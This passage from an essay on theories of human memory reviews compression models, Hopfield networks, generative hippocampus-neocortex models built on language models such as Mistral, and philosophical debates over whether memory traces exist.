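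In *Graceful forgetting*, de Cheveigné (2026) compares memory to a diary that can never exceed 1,000 words. Its owner must rewrite it all every day to make room for the latest news, working only from the previous version. The owner should keep summaries that will be useful for many purposes, because nobody knows which questions will come up later. De Cheveigné considers it a strain to treat memory as a message sent once through a narrow channel.

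Surprising events cause a more serious difficulty because people tend to remember them, as they did the sailboat in the kitchen. If the generative model is correct, an event to which it assigns a very low probability is probably a coincidence that will not recur, so a system short of space should discard it first.

*Adaptive compression as a unifying framework for episodic and semantic memory* (Nagy, Orbán and Wu, 2025) acknowledges this failure and traces it to the assumption that the person already knows how the world works. In its example, someone learning to make coffee in an unfamiliar pot notices that the beans and the grind affect the taste, assumes that the water temperature does not, and stops remembering it. One day the coffee is terrible because he started with cold water, but he can't work this out because he has discarded the temperatures of all his earlier attempts.

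He could guard against this by keeping track of every theory about what affects what, but even four variables allow 543 causal structures, and a fifth raises the number to about 29,000. Nagy and colleagues suggest that people keep one working theory in semantic memory, which they use to compress ordinary events, and store surprising events in much greater detail in episodic memory. If the theory proves wrong, they can use those episodes to build a better one. In a simulation of learning to sort animals into species, a learner without episodes often settled on too few species. A learner that kept a small store of past examples did much better.

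This proposal fits the evidence better than plain compression does, and it gives episodic memory a purpose. It also adds to the original theory's standard for a good memory, which was to reproduce the past as accurately as capacity allows. A good memory must now also be useful if people later discover that they have misunderstood the world.

### A story in at most 64 clauses

People visibly compress a story when they retell it, putting several events into one sentence. *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* (Georgiou, Can and colleagues, 2024) collected recalls of stories about personal experiences from large groups of people online. The longer the story, the more its readers summarised. When the researchers shuffled a story's clauses, readers recalled far less, although they recognised individual clauses just as well. What they did recall tended to follow the story's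 original order, which they had never seen, so they must have worked it out from what they knew about how events unfold.

To explain the summarising, Zhong, Can and colleagues (2025) suppose in *Random Tree Model of Meaningful Memory* that a reader stores a story as a tree. The top of the tree represents the whole story. The model divides the story into up to four pieces by placing three boundaries at random, then divides each piece in the same way. A branch ends when it reaches a single clause or when a piece fails to split. Each point on the tree holds a summary of the clauses below it.

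To recall the story, the reader follows every branch down from the top to the fourth level, or to the end of the branch if that comes first. Each stopping point produces one clause of the retelling. The tree splits three times between the first level and the fourth, so a retelling can have at most 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 clauses, however long the story is. Zhong and colleagues chose four branches and four levels because people can keep about four things in mind at once.

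For *N* stored clauses, the average length of the retelling is

C = 64 × (1 − P₀),

where P₀ is the probability that a position at the fourth level is empty because the random boundaries left nothing there. The formula gives about 7.8 clauses for a story with 10 stored clauses and 12.9 for one with 20. Doubling the material therefore adds only about two-thirds to the retelling, and each recalled clause has to cover more of the story. If someone stored 640 clauses, each clause of the retelling would have to cover at least ten on average.

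Zhong and colleagues compared the model's predictions with 100 readers' recalls of each of 11 stories, which ranged from 19 to 194 clauses. They used GPT-4 to match each clause of a retelling to the parts of the story it covered. The lengths of the retellings and how much of the story each clause covered were close to the predictions, although the researchers had not adjusted the number of branches or levels to fit the data. When they repeated the matching with another language model, the results sometimes differed for the most abstract clauses, but the overall pattern was similar.

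The agreement is less impressive than it first appears, because the model requires an estimate of how much of the story each reader stored. The researchers got this estimate from the reader's own retelling by counting the story clauses it covered, which averaged about half of the story. The model therefore predicts how many clauses people will use to retell what they remember, but not how much they will forget. It also can't explain how a seal hunt becomes a fishing trip in a retelling, because it represents only the number of clauses, not their content.

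The model is still useful for the comparison with programs because its retelling consists of summaries that were not in the story, yet recall involves no chance. Readers divide the story randomly when they store it, but once the tree exists, a fixed procedure determines which summaries come out. In this respect the model resembles a program reading stored records, except that the reader composed the records while trying to understand the story.

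### Can any bias be called optimal?

A weakness of all these models is that a theorist who can choose the prior freely can justify almost any error. A witness who recalls a 5-foot-8 burglar as 5 feet 9 may expect men to be 5 feet 10 and give that expectation half the weight, or expect them to be 6 feet and give it a quarter. Either way, her answer is the best possible estimate for someone with that prior and a trace of the right precision. If the theorist is free to choose either prior, calling her answer optimal adds nothing to the observation that it was an inch off.

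One remedy is to assume that people's priors match the material they have seen, so that the experimenter can calculate them. In 2000 Huttenlocher and her colleagues reported that people who reproduced the lengths of lines shifted their answers towards the average of all the lines. Sean Duffy, who co-authored some of the later studies supporting this category adjustment model, came to doubt the finding. In *On the Category Adjustment Model* (Duffy and Smith, 2017), 41 people each reproduced 192 lines. Their answers shifted towards the last few lines they had seen, not towards the running average, and showed no sign that they had learned the overall distribution. The earlier analysis could not separate these explanations because it averaged the answers before testing them.

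Crawford (2019), in *Reply to Duffy and Smith's (2018) reexamination*, defends the model with data from a related experiment. One group saw mostly short lines in the first half and mostly long ones in the second, and another group saw the reverse. In the second half, both groups shifted towards the average of everything they had seen. If only recent lines mattered, the groups should have been biased towards different lengths. In Crawford's analysis, the running average and the last three lines both had some influence, with weights of about 0.11 and 0.09 respectively.

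Crawford also argues that the model does not require people's priors to match the material. For instance, people often misremember locations as closer to places unrelated to where the objects appeared. This shift still grows when the trace is likely to be less precise, as the formula predicts. Crawford therefore regards the model as "descriptive rather than normative", meaning it describes how people combine a trace with an expectation without implying that the result is the best possible.

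This defence keeps the weighted average but not the claim that distortion makes memory more accurate. If the apples in the earlier example had averaged 0.2 while the woman still expected 0.4, her weighted average would have more than twice the mean squared error of the raw trace. The formula also doesn't specify how people arrive at their answers. MINERVA 2 can blend one trace with others like it without calculating any probabilities, and if recent traces were stronger, it would also shift recall towards recent lines.

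Rate–distortion theory has a second free choice, the measure of distortion. Whether a witness remembers the gun or the hat, a theorist can say that errors about that detail matter more to her. Nagy, Orbán and Wu themselves call this choice a "degree of freedom", and they mention giving extra weight to errors that involve danger or reward.

The models of word lists, chess and drawings are less open to this charge, because the measure comes from what the model learned about text, games or sketches rather than from people's mistakes. But the amount of compression did not come from the theory. *Semantic Compression of Episodic Memories* (Nagy, Török and Orbán, 2018), an earlier version of the work on drawings, selected a β of 0.7 and then widened the spread of the stored values tenfold to imitate stronger compression. The later paper acknowledges that researchers have to measure which β corresponds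 to which delay. The theory can predict that a figure labelled "eyeglasses" will come to look more like eyeglasses, but it can't predict how much the figure will have changed after a week.

A fair test has to fix the prior and the measure of distortion before anyone looks at the errors. Hemmer and Steyvers fixed the prior by asking a separate group how big fruit and vegetables are, which is why their results for shapes could prove the basic model wrong. Zhou, Noh and colleagues (2025), in *A compressed code for memory discrimination*, did something similar for compression. They used neural networks to calculate how much information about each picture a system would discard for a given amount of distortion, then tested how well people could tell the pictures they had seen from similar lures. People did worse on the pictures that the networks compressed most, both immediately and a week later.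 However, the study tested recognition rather than recall.

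## The case for recall as generation by a trained network

Theories of compression explain which details a person should keep, and rely on semantic memory to fill in the rest. They explain much less about how a brain could develop a network that fills in details, or what happens to the traces of single events while that network learns. Generative accounts of recall, in which a trained network rebuilds an event from a small trace, are attempts to explain both. The idea comes partly from a defect in a much older kind of memory network.

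### Low points in a landscape

Hopfield pictured memories as valleys and recall as a raindrop running downhill. This picture describes a mathematical model from *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982). The model is a network of simple units, each either 1 or −1. The strength of the connection between two units is the number of stored memories in which they agree minus the number in which they disagree.

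The height of the landscape is a quantity called energy. Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, write it in a form equivalent to

E = −½(m₁² + m₂² + … + mₖ²),

where each m is the match between the network's current state and one stored memory, counted as features that agree minus features that disagree. The network changes one unit at a time whenever the change lowers the energy, and it stops when no single change would.

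Suppose the woman in the restaurant has had three earlier dinners, and the network represents each by eight features. Each dinner had all but two of them. The first lacked bread and candles, the second lacked flowers and music, and the third lacked soup and dessert. All three had a tablecloth and wine. The table gives the energy of three states, first with the squares in Hopfield's formula and then with cubes and a factor of ⅓ instead of ½.

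| State | Match with each dinner | Energy with squares | Energy with cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first dinner | 8, 0, 0 | −32 | −171 |
| A dinner with all eight features | 4, 4, 4 | −24 | −64 |
| The same dinner without bread | 6, 2, 2 | −22 | −77 |

With squares, the first dinner is a low point, as it should be. But so is the dinner with all eight features, because removing any one of them raises the energy. If the woman's cue is only the tablecloth and the other units all update together, the network goes straight to this complete dinner, which she never had. Physicists call such a low point a spurious state. MINERVA 2 also recalled a dinner that never took place, but it created the blend by adding traces together at retrieval, whereas a Hopfield network's energy landscape contains the blend before any cue is given.

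Cubes remove it, because taking away the bread now lowers the energy from −64 to −77, and taking away the candles as well leads down to the first dinner. Steeper functions therefore favour copying over blending, and they also let the network store more memories. For random patterns, Hopfield's version can store only about 0.14 memories per unit, or 140 in a network of 1,000 units. With cubes, the capacity grows with the square of the number of units, and with an exponential function it grows far faster. Researchers call networks with these steeper functions modern Hopfield networks or dense associative memories.

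When a network is given more memories than it can hold, they stop being low points in its energy landscape and reliable recall breaks down. Krotov and colleagues point out that the network is still useful at that stage, as a generative model.

### From copying to inventing

Researchers long treated spurious states as damage to memory. *Memorization to Generalization* (2025) argues that they are an early sign of generalisation in diffusion models, which generate images by removing random noise step by step. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) follows the change as the training set grows. A diffusion model trained on a few images can only reproduce them. With more images it begins to produce blends that match none of them, and with many more it produces new images freely.

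The simplest demonstration uses points on a circle. A model trained on two points returns those two. With about nine training points, it also settles on a few points that weren't in its training data. With 1,000, the points it settles on form a continuous ring, and the model has learned the circle.

Pham found a similar change in models of text. As the training set grew, the models became worse at restoring damaged sentences from that set and better at restoring new ones, until they did both about equally well. At that stage, a model's success in restoring a sentence is no evidence that it was trained on that sentence. These systems are not models of human memory, and Pham did not compare them with people, but they show that one retrieval process can return an old item or make up a new one, depending on the size of the training set.

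### A teacher and a student

A brain has to remember an event that happened only once and also learn slowly what events of that kind are usually like. *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) gives these jobs to separate networks. A modern Hopfield network represents the hippocampus and stores each event after a single exposure. When it receives random noise, it settles on one of its stored events. This represents replay, the return of earlier patterns of activity in the hippocampus during rest.

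The second network represents the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, and learns from the replay. It is a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt images. Spens and Burgess used 20 numbers per image and 10,000 replayed pictures of coloured shapes in a room. After training, the second network could restore a damaged picture without the first.

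The trained network could also produce pictures of rooms it had never seen, from numbers that didn't correspond to any stored picture. The model uses the same mechanism for recall and imagination, which fits the finding that people with damage to the hippocampus and surrounding areas often have trouble imagining scenes as well as remembering them.

The rebuilt images are more typical than the originals. Two handwritten sevens, for example, look more alike after recall. People tend to remember an unusually close-up photograph as showing more of the scene than it did, and some studies find that they remember unusually distant views as showing less. When Spens and Burgess zoomed their pictures in or out, the network shifted both kinds towards the usual view.

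A network that recalled scenes only from its predictions would lose the skull in Brewer and Treyens's office. An extended version of the model therefore compares each scene with the second network's prediction. The hippocampal network stores the parts that the prediction got badly wrong, along with a compact description of the rest. At recall, the second network generates the predicted scene, and the stored parts replace the corresponding parts of it. Raising the error threshold for storing a part saves space but makes recall more typical. Because the comparison happens at encoding, a memory can be distorted within minutes, before any replay.

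Spens and Burgess also simulated the DRM lists. They trained the second network on the words that occur together in simple stories, then stored each list as a label and a compact description. Given the label, the model returned many of the list's words and often the lure. Longer lists made the lure more likely, as they do in people. The fit is only qualitative, but the model learned which words belong together from stories, whereas the main tests of fSAM took this information from people's word associations.

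In *The hippocampus as a generative model*, Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues propose instead that the hippocampus itself generates new sequences. They place it at the top of a hierarchy that infers the hidden causes of what a person senses. On their view, replay can include events that never happened, so the material that trains the rest of the brain may already be partly invented. In the 2024 simulations, by contrast, replay returned almost only stored events.

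### A gist and a few surprises

The 2024 model deals with still images and unordered words, so it cannot retell a story. In *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, Spens and Burgess (2026) replace the autoencoder with a language model, a network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They mostly use Mistral 7B. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant documents and passes them to a language model before it answers.

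To store a story, the system first turns the whole text into one long list of numbers, the gist vector. This takes up as much of the language model's input as a single token, which is a word or part of a word. The system then cuts the story into short phrases and measures how surprising each one is, given the gist. The measure is perplexity. If the language model gives the *n* tokens of a phrase the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

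perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each have a perplexity of 2. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.025, the perplexity is 20. The hippocampal network stores the gist vector and the phrases with the highest perplexity, and the experimenter decides how many phrases to keep.

Recall starts from a cue such as the story's first line. The system turns the cue into a vector too, finds the stored gist nearest to it, gives the language model that gist and the surprising phrases, and prompts it to describe what happened in detail. The language model generates the rest. In one example, a girl visits an aquarium and takes a nap on the way. The system stored the gist and the nap. The retelling included both, and added that her favourite part was the shark tank, which the original did not mention. If the woman remembered her dinner this way, she would have stored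 the overcooked fish and the broken glass, and added the bread during recall.

Spens and Burgess tested recall of 500 very short stories with five kinds of trace: none, the gist alone, the gist with one or three surprising phrases, and the full text. Richer traces took up more space and gave more accurate recall. The gist with a few phrases was a compromise between space and accuracy, as expected from rate–distortion theory.

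The procedure claim holds for this model because every step runs on a computer. But nobody could write down the rule that put the shark tank into the story, because the knowledge behind it is spread across billions of connection strengths. The additions do not depend on chance either. The language model's temperature setting controls how often it chooses less likely words. At the lowest setting, the same trace and cue always produce the same story, and that story still contains distortions.

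### Learning from its own retellings

The model also changes how consolidation works. The hippocampal network never kept the original story to replay, so the system rebuilds it from the trace and trains the language model on the result, until the language model can roughly retell the story from the first line alone. The outcome is what Spens and Burgess call an "approximation of an approximation", because the language model learns any detail added in the first reconstruction and training introduces errors of its own.

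In one of the 500 stories, Jane starts a new job, oversleeps on her first day, arrives an hour late and makes a bad impression. The first reconstruction kept the oversleeping and the late arrival but added that she got lost looking for the office. In the language model's own version early in training, Jane worked hard to learn new skills and worried about mistakes. Later in training, she overslept, arrived late and struggled to find the office. After the model had gone on to learn many other stories, she was saving up for a house.

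The language model had also learned facts it could use outside the story. When asked why Jane was late, it gave traffic as the reason before consolidation and oversleeping afterwards, and its score on 50 such questions rose. After consolidation, it held no separate record of Jane's first day, because training on all 500 stories had adjusted the same set of connections. A memory therefore starts in the hippocampal network as something close to what the stored-records account describes, and ends up in the language model, where no one could locate it or read it out on its own.

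In these runs Spens and Burgess stored only the gist, which made the results easier to interpret. They acknowledge that this biases recall more strongly towards what is expected, so the full model might not have produced a story in which Jane looks for the office. They also found that the language model forgot old stories faster than people would, and suggest that brains protect old memories in ways that language models do not.

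The researchers compared these changes with human memory using two collections of texts. One contains 2,779 written accounts of events in people's lives, with 1,319 retellings from months later. The other contains 458 transcripts of people recalling one of four stories straight after hearing it. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how concrete, detailed and specific each text was. The later accounts of people's lives scored lower than the earlier ones, and the recalled stories scored lower than the originals. In the simulation, scores fell when the system first stored a story and fell again after consolidation. People and the model both replaced rarer words with more common ones.

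The two human collections each cover half of this sequence. There is no record of what happened in the autobiographical events, and no one retold the four stories months later. So the comparison supports the direction of the changes but not their size. It also doesn't distinguish this model from others, because almost any theory in which details fade before gist predicts vaguer accounts. Spens and Burgess checked that the decline was not just due to shorter texts, and they concede that someone with a perfect memory might retell a story in more familiar words.

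### Five backgrounds for one ghost story

Bartlett attributed many of the changes his participants made when retelling a story to what they already knew, but he could not vary their background knowledge to test this. Researchers can do so more easily with a network. Spens and Burgess trained five copies of Mistral, each on ten passes through 1,000 Wikipedia articles about a different topic (politics, health, the universe, sport or nature). They then trained every copy on "The War of the Ghosts" and had it continue the story from the opening words.

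The intrusions matched the topic of the articles each network was trained on. In the nature network's version, a party of men went out in a canoe to hunt caribou. In the health network's version, a doctor bandaged a man's wound and gave him medicine. In the sport network's version, the men played football and the men from Egulac won. Some of the men were acquitted of a charge in the politics network's version, and a god brought forth the sun and the moon in the universe network's. Across 100 retellings per network, the story moved closer in meaning to the network's training articles.

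The five networks began alike and learned the same story, so this is good evidence that prior knowledge causes the intrusions within the model. It is less clear that the experiment reproduces what happened to the seal hunt. Each network was trained on up to five million characters about one subject shortly before it learned the story, which is more like spending months reading about that subject than like growing up in England. The researchers also counted every new word as an intrusion, so a harmless paraphrase counts as much as adding a football match. The examples above come from retellings generated at a higher temperature than in the main comparison, so they contain more unlikely words.

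The five networks also learned from the original text, although the theory says that the brain replays a reconstruction. Spens and Burgess did this to separate the effect of consolidation from that of compression. In another run, they compressed the story to its gist and trained the network on its own reconstruction. The retellings were further from the original after this training than before it. Spens and Burgess compare this with Bergman and Roediger's finding that distortion grows with delay. Distortion increases in both cases, but the model doesn't represent elapsed time, so it cannot predict how distorted a story should be after a week or six months.

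### Endings added and endings lost

A harder test concerns mistakes that go in opposite directions. In experiments by Petar Raykov and colleagues, people watched videos that ended at a natural point, stopped too soon or ran too long. They often remembered an ending for the videos that stopped too soon and left out the extra part of those that ran too long. Both errors appeared after short and long delays.

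Spens and Burgess used 100 ordinary stories, 100 that they had cut short and 100 that they had extended. The shortened and extended stories were all the same length. Both before and after consolidation, the model invented endings more often for the shortened stories and dropped material more often from the extended ones. In one shortened story, Jake practises the guitar and the text stops during his audition for a band. In the model's retelling, the band accepts him and he becomes an excellent player. In one extended story, Emily runs after her runaway dog and later starts using a leash, before the text switches to a fragment about peer pressure. The model's retelling ends when she finds the dog.

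Information loss alone would explain the omissions but not the invented endings, so this result is stronger evidence for generation than the falling scores for detail. However, the extended stories are a weak match for the videos. The researchers added text from unrelated stories where necessary to make the lengths equal, and an irrelevant fragment may be easier to lose than a real continuation. But the model stores phrases with high perplexity, which irrelevant fragments tend to have, so its storage rule should work against the effect. Whether the model drops such an ending should therefore depend on how many surprising phrases it stores.

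### What the language model already knew

Mistral had learned from an enormous amount of human writing before the simulations began. When it adds a shark tank to an aquarium, it draws on what people write about aquariums. Its mistakes therefore show that a system with human-like knowledge can make human-like errors, but they don't show that replaying one person's experiences could produce that knowledge.

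Spens and Burgess reply that some network which learns to predict replayed sequences, and which works together with specific memories, accounts for a wide range of findings. They do not claim that language models mirror the brain. They also trained a smaller language model, GPT-2, from scratch on routes through 100,000 imaginary grids of nine places, each place named with random letters. It could then work out facts about new grids by combining two memories. If *cd* is east of *ab* and *ef* is south of *cd* in one memory, and *gh* is west of *ef* in the other, then *ab* must be north of *gh*. The network could not have got this answer from human writing. But the hippocampal part of this model stored the routes in full, and the test was of inference, not distortion. The 2024 model did make human-like errors without borrowed knowledge, though only with pictures and word lists. Neither version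 has learned about the world from replay alone and then misremembered a story as people do.

A separate problem is that the scoring may miss important details. Spens and Burgess mostly measured accuracy by turning two texts into vectors and calculating how similar the vectors were. This captures overall meaning, but a version in which Jane oversleeps and one in which she sits in traffic could get similar scores, even though that might be the only difference that matters for a witness. Bergman and Roediger instead counted how many of the story's separate statements people had distorted. Spens and Burgess also used GPT-4o-mini to rate the texts, which they say follows standard practice for annotation by language models.

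The model also assumes that the hippocampal trace fades once the language model can roughly retell the event, but does not simulate how it fades. Spens and Burgess point out that a gist vector's meaning depends on the version of the language model in use when the vector was stored. As the language model goes on learning, the same vector may come to represent something slightly different. They suggest that this drift might cause forgetting, and that traces which last for years may need some way to stay compatible with the changing language model.

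Until then, the hippocampal network retrieves the right trace almost every time. The model can add invented details when it recalls Ms Hall's stay at the hotel, but it will hardly ever recall Ms Hill's room number as Ms Hall's.

### Running out of room in two places

GENESIS (D'Alessandro, D'Amato and colleagues, 2026), a model from the Italian National Research Council, can make both kinds of error because it limits the capacity of two parts of memory separately. One autoencoder models the neocortex and another models the hippocampus. The researchers trained both on images of coloured handwritten digits and gave each a capacity of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits).

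The cortical part describes an image by its digit, its colour and the peculiarities of the handwriting. The capacity limit applies to the handwriting, so the model can redraw a particular red seven closely at 8 nats but draws much the same red seven every time at 0 nats. The model stores each description as a value in a key-value memory of the kind that Gershman and colleagues describe. The key is a version of the description that the hippocampal part has compressed further, with a time stamp added. At recall, the cortical part turns the value with the best-matching key back into an image.

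If the cortical part is short of capacity, the model finds the right memory but rebuilds a typical example. If the hippocampal part is short of capacity, the keys resemble one another and the model often picks the wrong memory. This gets worse as the list grows (D'Alessandro and colleagues tested lists of 5 to 200 items). The stored values are unaffected, so when the model finds the right one, it can rebuild the image just as well.

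The model therefore predicts that if the woman was distracted during dinner, she should have no special difficulty finding the memory, but it should contain a standard restaurant meal. If her attention was good but the hippocampal key was poor, she should often fail to recall the evening, or recall a different one, but describe the right one accurately once a good cue leads her to it. D'Alessandro and colleagues propose testing this by loading or inhibiting cortical and hippocampal regions separately. Finding that both kinds of damage always increase together would count against the model.

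The time stamps give GENESIS some of the abilities of the context models. When the cue is close in time to the end of a list, the model is more likely to recall the last items, and this advantage shrinks after a delay. If time is given less weight and content more, the model goes from one item to a similar one that was far away on the list.

GENESIS can also separate memories into parts and recombine them. It can combine the shape of a green two with the red of another digit to make a red two, even when its training included no red twos. The result keeps the handwriting of the original two, so it looks more like a real memory than a red two that the cortical part generates from scratch. D'Alessandro and colleagues speculate that storing such a combination as a new episode could create a false memory made from pieces of real ones, the kind that Wade and colleagues expected to find in the shopping-centre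 interviews.

So far, the evidence for GENESIS is that its results resemble well-known findings, not that they closely fit people's answers. The model handles only ten digits and a few colours, which the researchers labelled for it during training. Its recognition test counts how often the model selects the correct key, so it does not measure how readily the model would accept a lure. The cortical part finishes learning before the experiments begin, so memories in GENESIS never consolidate. D'Alessandro and colleagues suggest adding consolidation by having the hippocampal part replay its memories to the cortical part, which is the arrangement Spens and Burgess started from.

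## The case that remembering is neither storage nor computation

Everyone who built the models described so far agrees that an experience leaves something behind and that the brain computes an answer from it. A minority of philosophers and psychologists reject one or both of these ideas, using two different arguments. The argument from error is that recall is not computation, because computers give back what they stored and people don't. The argument from content is that talk of stored memories makes no sense or explains nothing, an objection that would apply even to someone who never made a mistake.

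### Seeing a boat capsize

Doubts about memory traces are older than the digital computer. *The explanatory indispensability of memory traces* (De Brigard, 2020) begins its modern history of the debate with Bertrand Russell, who proposed in 1921 that a past experience can directly cause a recollection, despite the time between them. Russell preferred this to positing causes nobody could observe, because so little was known about the brain.

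Ludwig Wittgenstein went further in remarks from the 1940s. He imagined recognising a man he had met years before and remembering his name, and asked, "Why must a trace have been left behind?" He suggested that some psychological regularities might correspond to nothing in physiology, and that if this upset our idea of causation, it was "high time" something did. He allowed that an event may leave something in the organism, but said this "isn't the memory".

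His student Norman Malcolm made the clearest case. In 1963 Malcolm held that saying someone remembers something implies nothing about causes. Three years later C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher argued that a person remembers an event only if experiencing it helped to cause the recollection. By 1977 Malcolm accepted a version of this, but he denied that it requires a trace. Suppose you tell someone that a boat capsized last week, and she asks how you know. "Because I saw it" is a good causal answer. If she then asked whether you were certain that a process had been going on inside you ever since, the question would seem irrelevant. Malcolm thought philosophers inferred traces only because they disliked the idea of a cause acting across a gap in time.

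Malcolm set a high standard for a trace. It had to result from the experience, cause the recollection, keep the content of the experience unchanged, and share the experience's structure. Few of the models in earlier sections contain anything that would meet all four conditions, so someone can agree with Malcolm about traces of this kind and still think that experiences leave lasting changes that make recall possible.

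### Drawing a dollar bill

*The empty brain*, a 2016 essay by the psychologist Robert Epstein, is the best-known popular version of the argument from error. Epstein describes asking a student to draw a dollar bill from memory in as much detail as possible. He then covers the drawing, tapes a real bill to the board and asks the student to draw it again. The drawing from memory is typically far worse, although the student has seen thousands of bills. Epstein concludes that the brain contains no representation of a dollar bill. He also cites Bartlett's finding that people retell the same story differently, and contrasts people with computers, which "store exact copies of data".

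This argument works only if a program returns what it stored, or at least a faithful version of the original, and many programs don't. The Xerox scanners printed an 8 where the page had a 6, and a Hopfield network that has stored three dinners can settle on a fourth that never took place. A program can also fill gaps by chance. Suppose a program has stored four of the ten main features of a dollar bill, and for each of the other six it picks at random between two plausible designs, one of them correct. On average it will get seven features right. It will usually draw a different bill each time, and it will draw a perfect one about once in 64 attempts. The errors occur because the stored data describe the bill incompletely, even though the computer preserves those data exactly and follows the program's instructions at every step, including the random choices.

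The other premise, that people fail to return what they stored, is hard to establish. Epstein's exercise compares a drawing with a banknote, not with what the student stored. Someone who only glances at a bill to check its value may have stored very little about it, and the drawing may be faithful to that. People can also remember very accurately, as the visitors on the hospital tour did. If errors were evidence against computation, this accuracy should be evidence for it.

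Epstein doesn't accept that. If the student had memorised the bill and then drawn it well, he writes, she would only have become better prepared to draw it, much as a pianist learns a concerto without taking in a copy of the sheet music. He would reach the same conclusion from a good drawing as from a bad one, so the drawings cannot be his evidence for it. He is really objecting to the idea that brains store anything.

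He also accuses his opponents of bad logic. Computers behave intelligently and process information, but it doesn't follow that everything intelligent processes information. He is right about the logic, but the case for a model such as fSAM rests on what it predicts about recall, not on this inference. Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016) replied to Epstein that genomes, immune systems and brains all seem to process information. That defends only the loosest reading of the computational claim, because a standard that immune systems also meet reveals nothing special about remembering.

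Epstein's favourite alternative comes from baseball. Michael McBeath and his colleagues proposed in 1995 that a fielder catches a ball by running so that it stays in a constant visual relationship to the scenery, rather than by estimating the force and angle of the hit and calculating where the ball will land. Epstein calls this "completely free of computations, representations and algorithms". But the method works only because the ball is in sight. A woman recalling a dinner from last month can no longer perceive it, which is what led people to suppose that she must have kept something of it.

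### What a tree's rings contain

The argument from content is more serious. Hutto and Peeters (2018), in *The Roots of Remembering*, defend radical enactivism, the view that the basic forms of mental life are ways of acting and have no content. By content they mean something that represents the world as being a certain way, and so can be correct or incorrect. They welcome the evidence that people reconstruct the past, but object that in most theories of reconstruction, memories are still built from stored content.

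Hutto and Peeters call the difficulty the hard problem of content. Science has one well-understood notion of information, covariance. The number of rings in a tree varies with its age, so the rings carry information about the age. But covariance is a relation between two things, and they can't see how a brain could pick up a relation, encode it and store it. A theorist who means something richer by information, such as a message in a neural code, has to explain what gives the message its meaning. They argue nobody has yet done so in terms acceptable in natural science.

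Hutto and Peeters explain remembering in terms of skill rather than stored content. Someone who remembers how to ride a bicycle repeats a practised pattern of response and adjusts it to the road, and few people think she consults a description. Hutto and Peeters extend this account to other kinds of memory. Some leading actors in Shakespeare's time, for example, had to remember about 71 roles. They had help from the rhythm of the verse, the other actors, the layout of the playhouse and sheets of paper with minimal cues. One scholar explained how they managed by saying that they offloaded information into their surroundings. Hutto and Peeters ask which information was offloaded, and how. They think it is enough to say that the actors had practised in that setting and could perform there.

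Memory for particular events is the hardest case for them. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian describes a person who remembers that it has been sunny all week, infers that today will be sunny too and leaves the umbrella at home. In his view, only stored information can explain this, because the memory affects the person's behaviour through reasoning. Hutto and Peeters reply that the person might re-enact something from each day and then judge that the week was sunny. On their account, the judgement has content, but the person forms it on the spot. The re-enactments only re-create parts of earlier patterns of brain activity and need not represent anything.

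This works only if the re-enactments are the right ones. Each of the seven days was either sunny or not, which makes 2⁷, or 128, possible weeks. If the person can reliably say which days were sunny, with no diary or other help, then each possible week would have to leave her brain in a different state. That requires at least 128 states, enough to carry seven bits. This is true whether the states are written records, connection strengths or habits, and it relies only on covariance, the notion of information that Hutto and Peeters accept. A reconstruction of last week therefore needs some material that depends on last week. General know-how about weather would not be enough, because it would give the same answer whatever the week had been like.

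That calculation does not prove that the brain states have content in Hutto and Peeters's sense, but computational models may not need them to. MINERVA 2 multiplies and adds ones and minus ones, and it gets the same result whether or not anyone can explain what makes the first feature stand for bread. Recall could be computation without content on the account that requires only parts whose function is to manipulate physical properties step by step. If Hutto and Peeters are right, a weaker version of the procedure claim still holds, in which the steps operate on lasting states that depend on the past, not on messages about it. That version would not explain how those states come to be about a particular dinner, and the modellers have not explained it either.

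Brette's *The brain, in theory* (2026) objects to the idea of the program itself, arguing that organisms are not engineered, so concepts such as code and computation suit them badly. According to an excerpt in The Transmitter, one reason is that in a typical network model, the modeller holds the connection strengths fixed while the network runs and changes them from outside. Brains have no outside modeller, and their connections change as part of the same process as everything else. This is a good objection to Atkinson and Shiffrin's programmer at a console. It is weaker against models that include their own learning rule, because their connections change by a definite procedure while the model runs.

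### Why Mary forgot

De Brigard thinks Malcolm went wrong by considering only successful recall. Suppose you and your friend Mary watched the boat capsize from the same spot, looking the same way with equally good eyes. A week later, you remember it and she doesn't. "Because I saw it" can't explain the difference, since Mary saw it too.

He compares this to a poisoning. Two people swallow cyanide, and one dies while the other turns pink and short of breath but survives. The cyanide explains the death, but to explain why only one of them died, a coroner has to look at what happened after they swallowed it. Perhaps high levels of a form of vitamin B12 in the survivor's blood bound the poison. De Brigard follows the philosopher James Woodward, for whom a causal explanation should show what would have happened if things had been different, and therefore where someone could have intervened. A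 doctor can give a poisoned patient nitrites, and a drug that causes amnesia could similarly have made Mary forget the boat after she saw it.

Some of De Brigard's examples support him better than others. If Mary wasn't paying attention, her experience differed from yours at the time, and Malcolm could cite that difference without mentioning a trace. But a drug she took after the experience must have acted on something the experience had left behind, or on her ability to recall anything at all. In experiments of this kind, Duncan found in 1949 that electroconvulsive shocks impaired the consolidation of what had just been learned, and in 1963 Flexner and colleagues impaired it in mice with an injection that blocked protein production in the hippocampus.

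De Brigard argues that a theory of successful recall cannot ignore gaps and errors. This is his reply to a possible objection, that Malcolm was writing only about remembering and that forgetting is a separate subject. He describes three more witnesses. One can't recall which way the boat rolled, another is wrong about the direction, and the third is wrong about the colour of the bow. It is hard to say which of them has remembered the event successfully.

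De Brigard's argument strongly supports a causal link that lasts from the experience to the recollection. It does not show that the link preserves content or shares the structure of the experience, and he concedes that constant change in the brain is a reason to rethink both requirements. Hutto and Peeters can therefore accept most of what he says. They largely endorse his earlier description of a trace as a disposition, meaning a tendency of certain brain regions, given the right cue, to become active again in roughly the pattern they had during the experience. They object only to his talk of encoding information.

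### Switching on a fear

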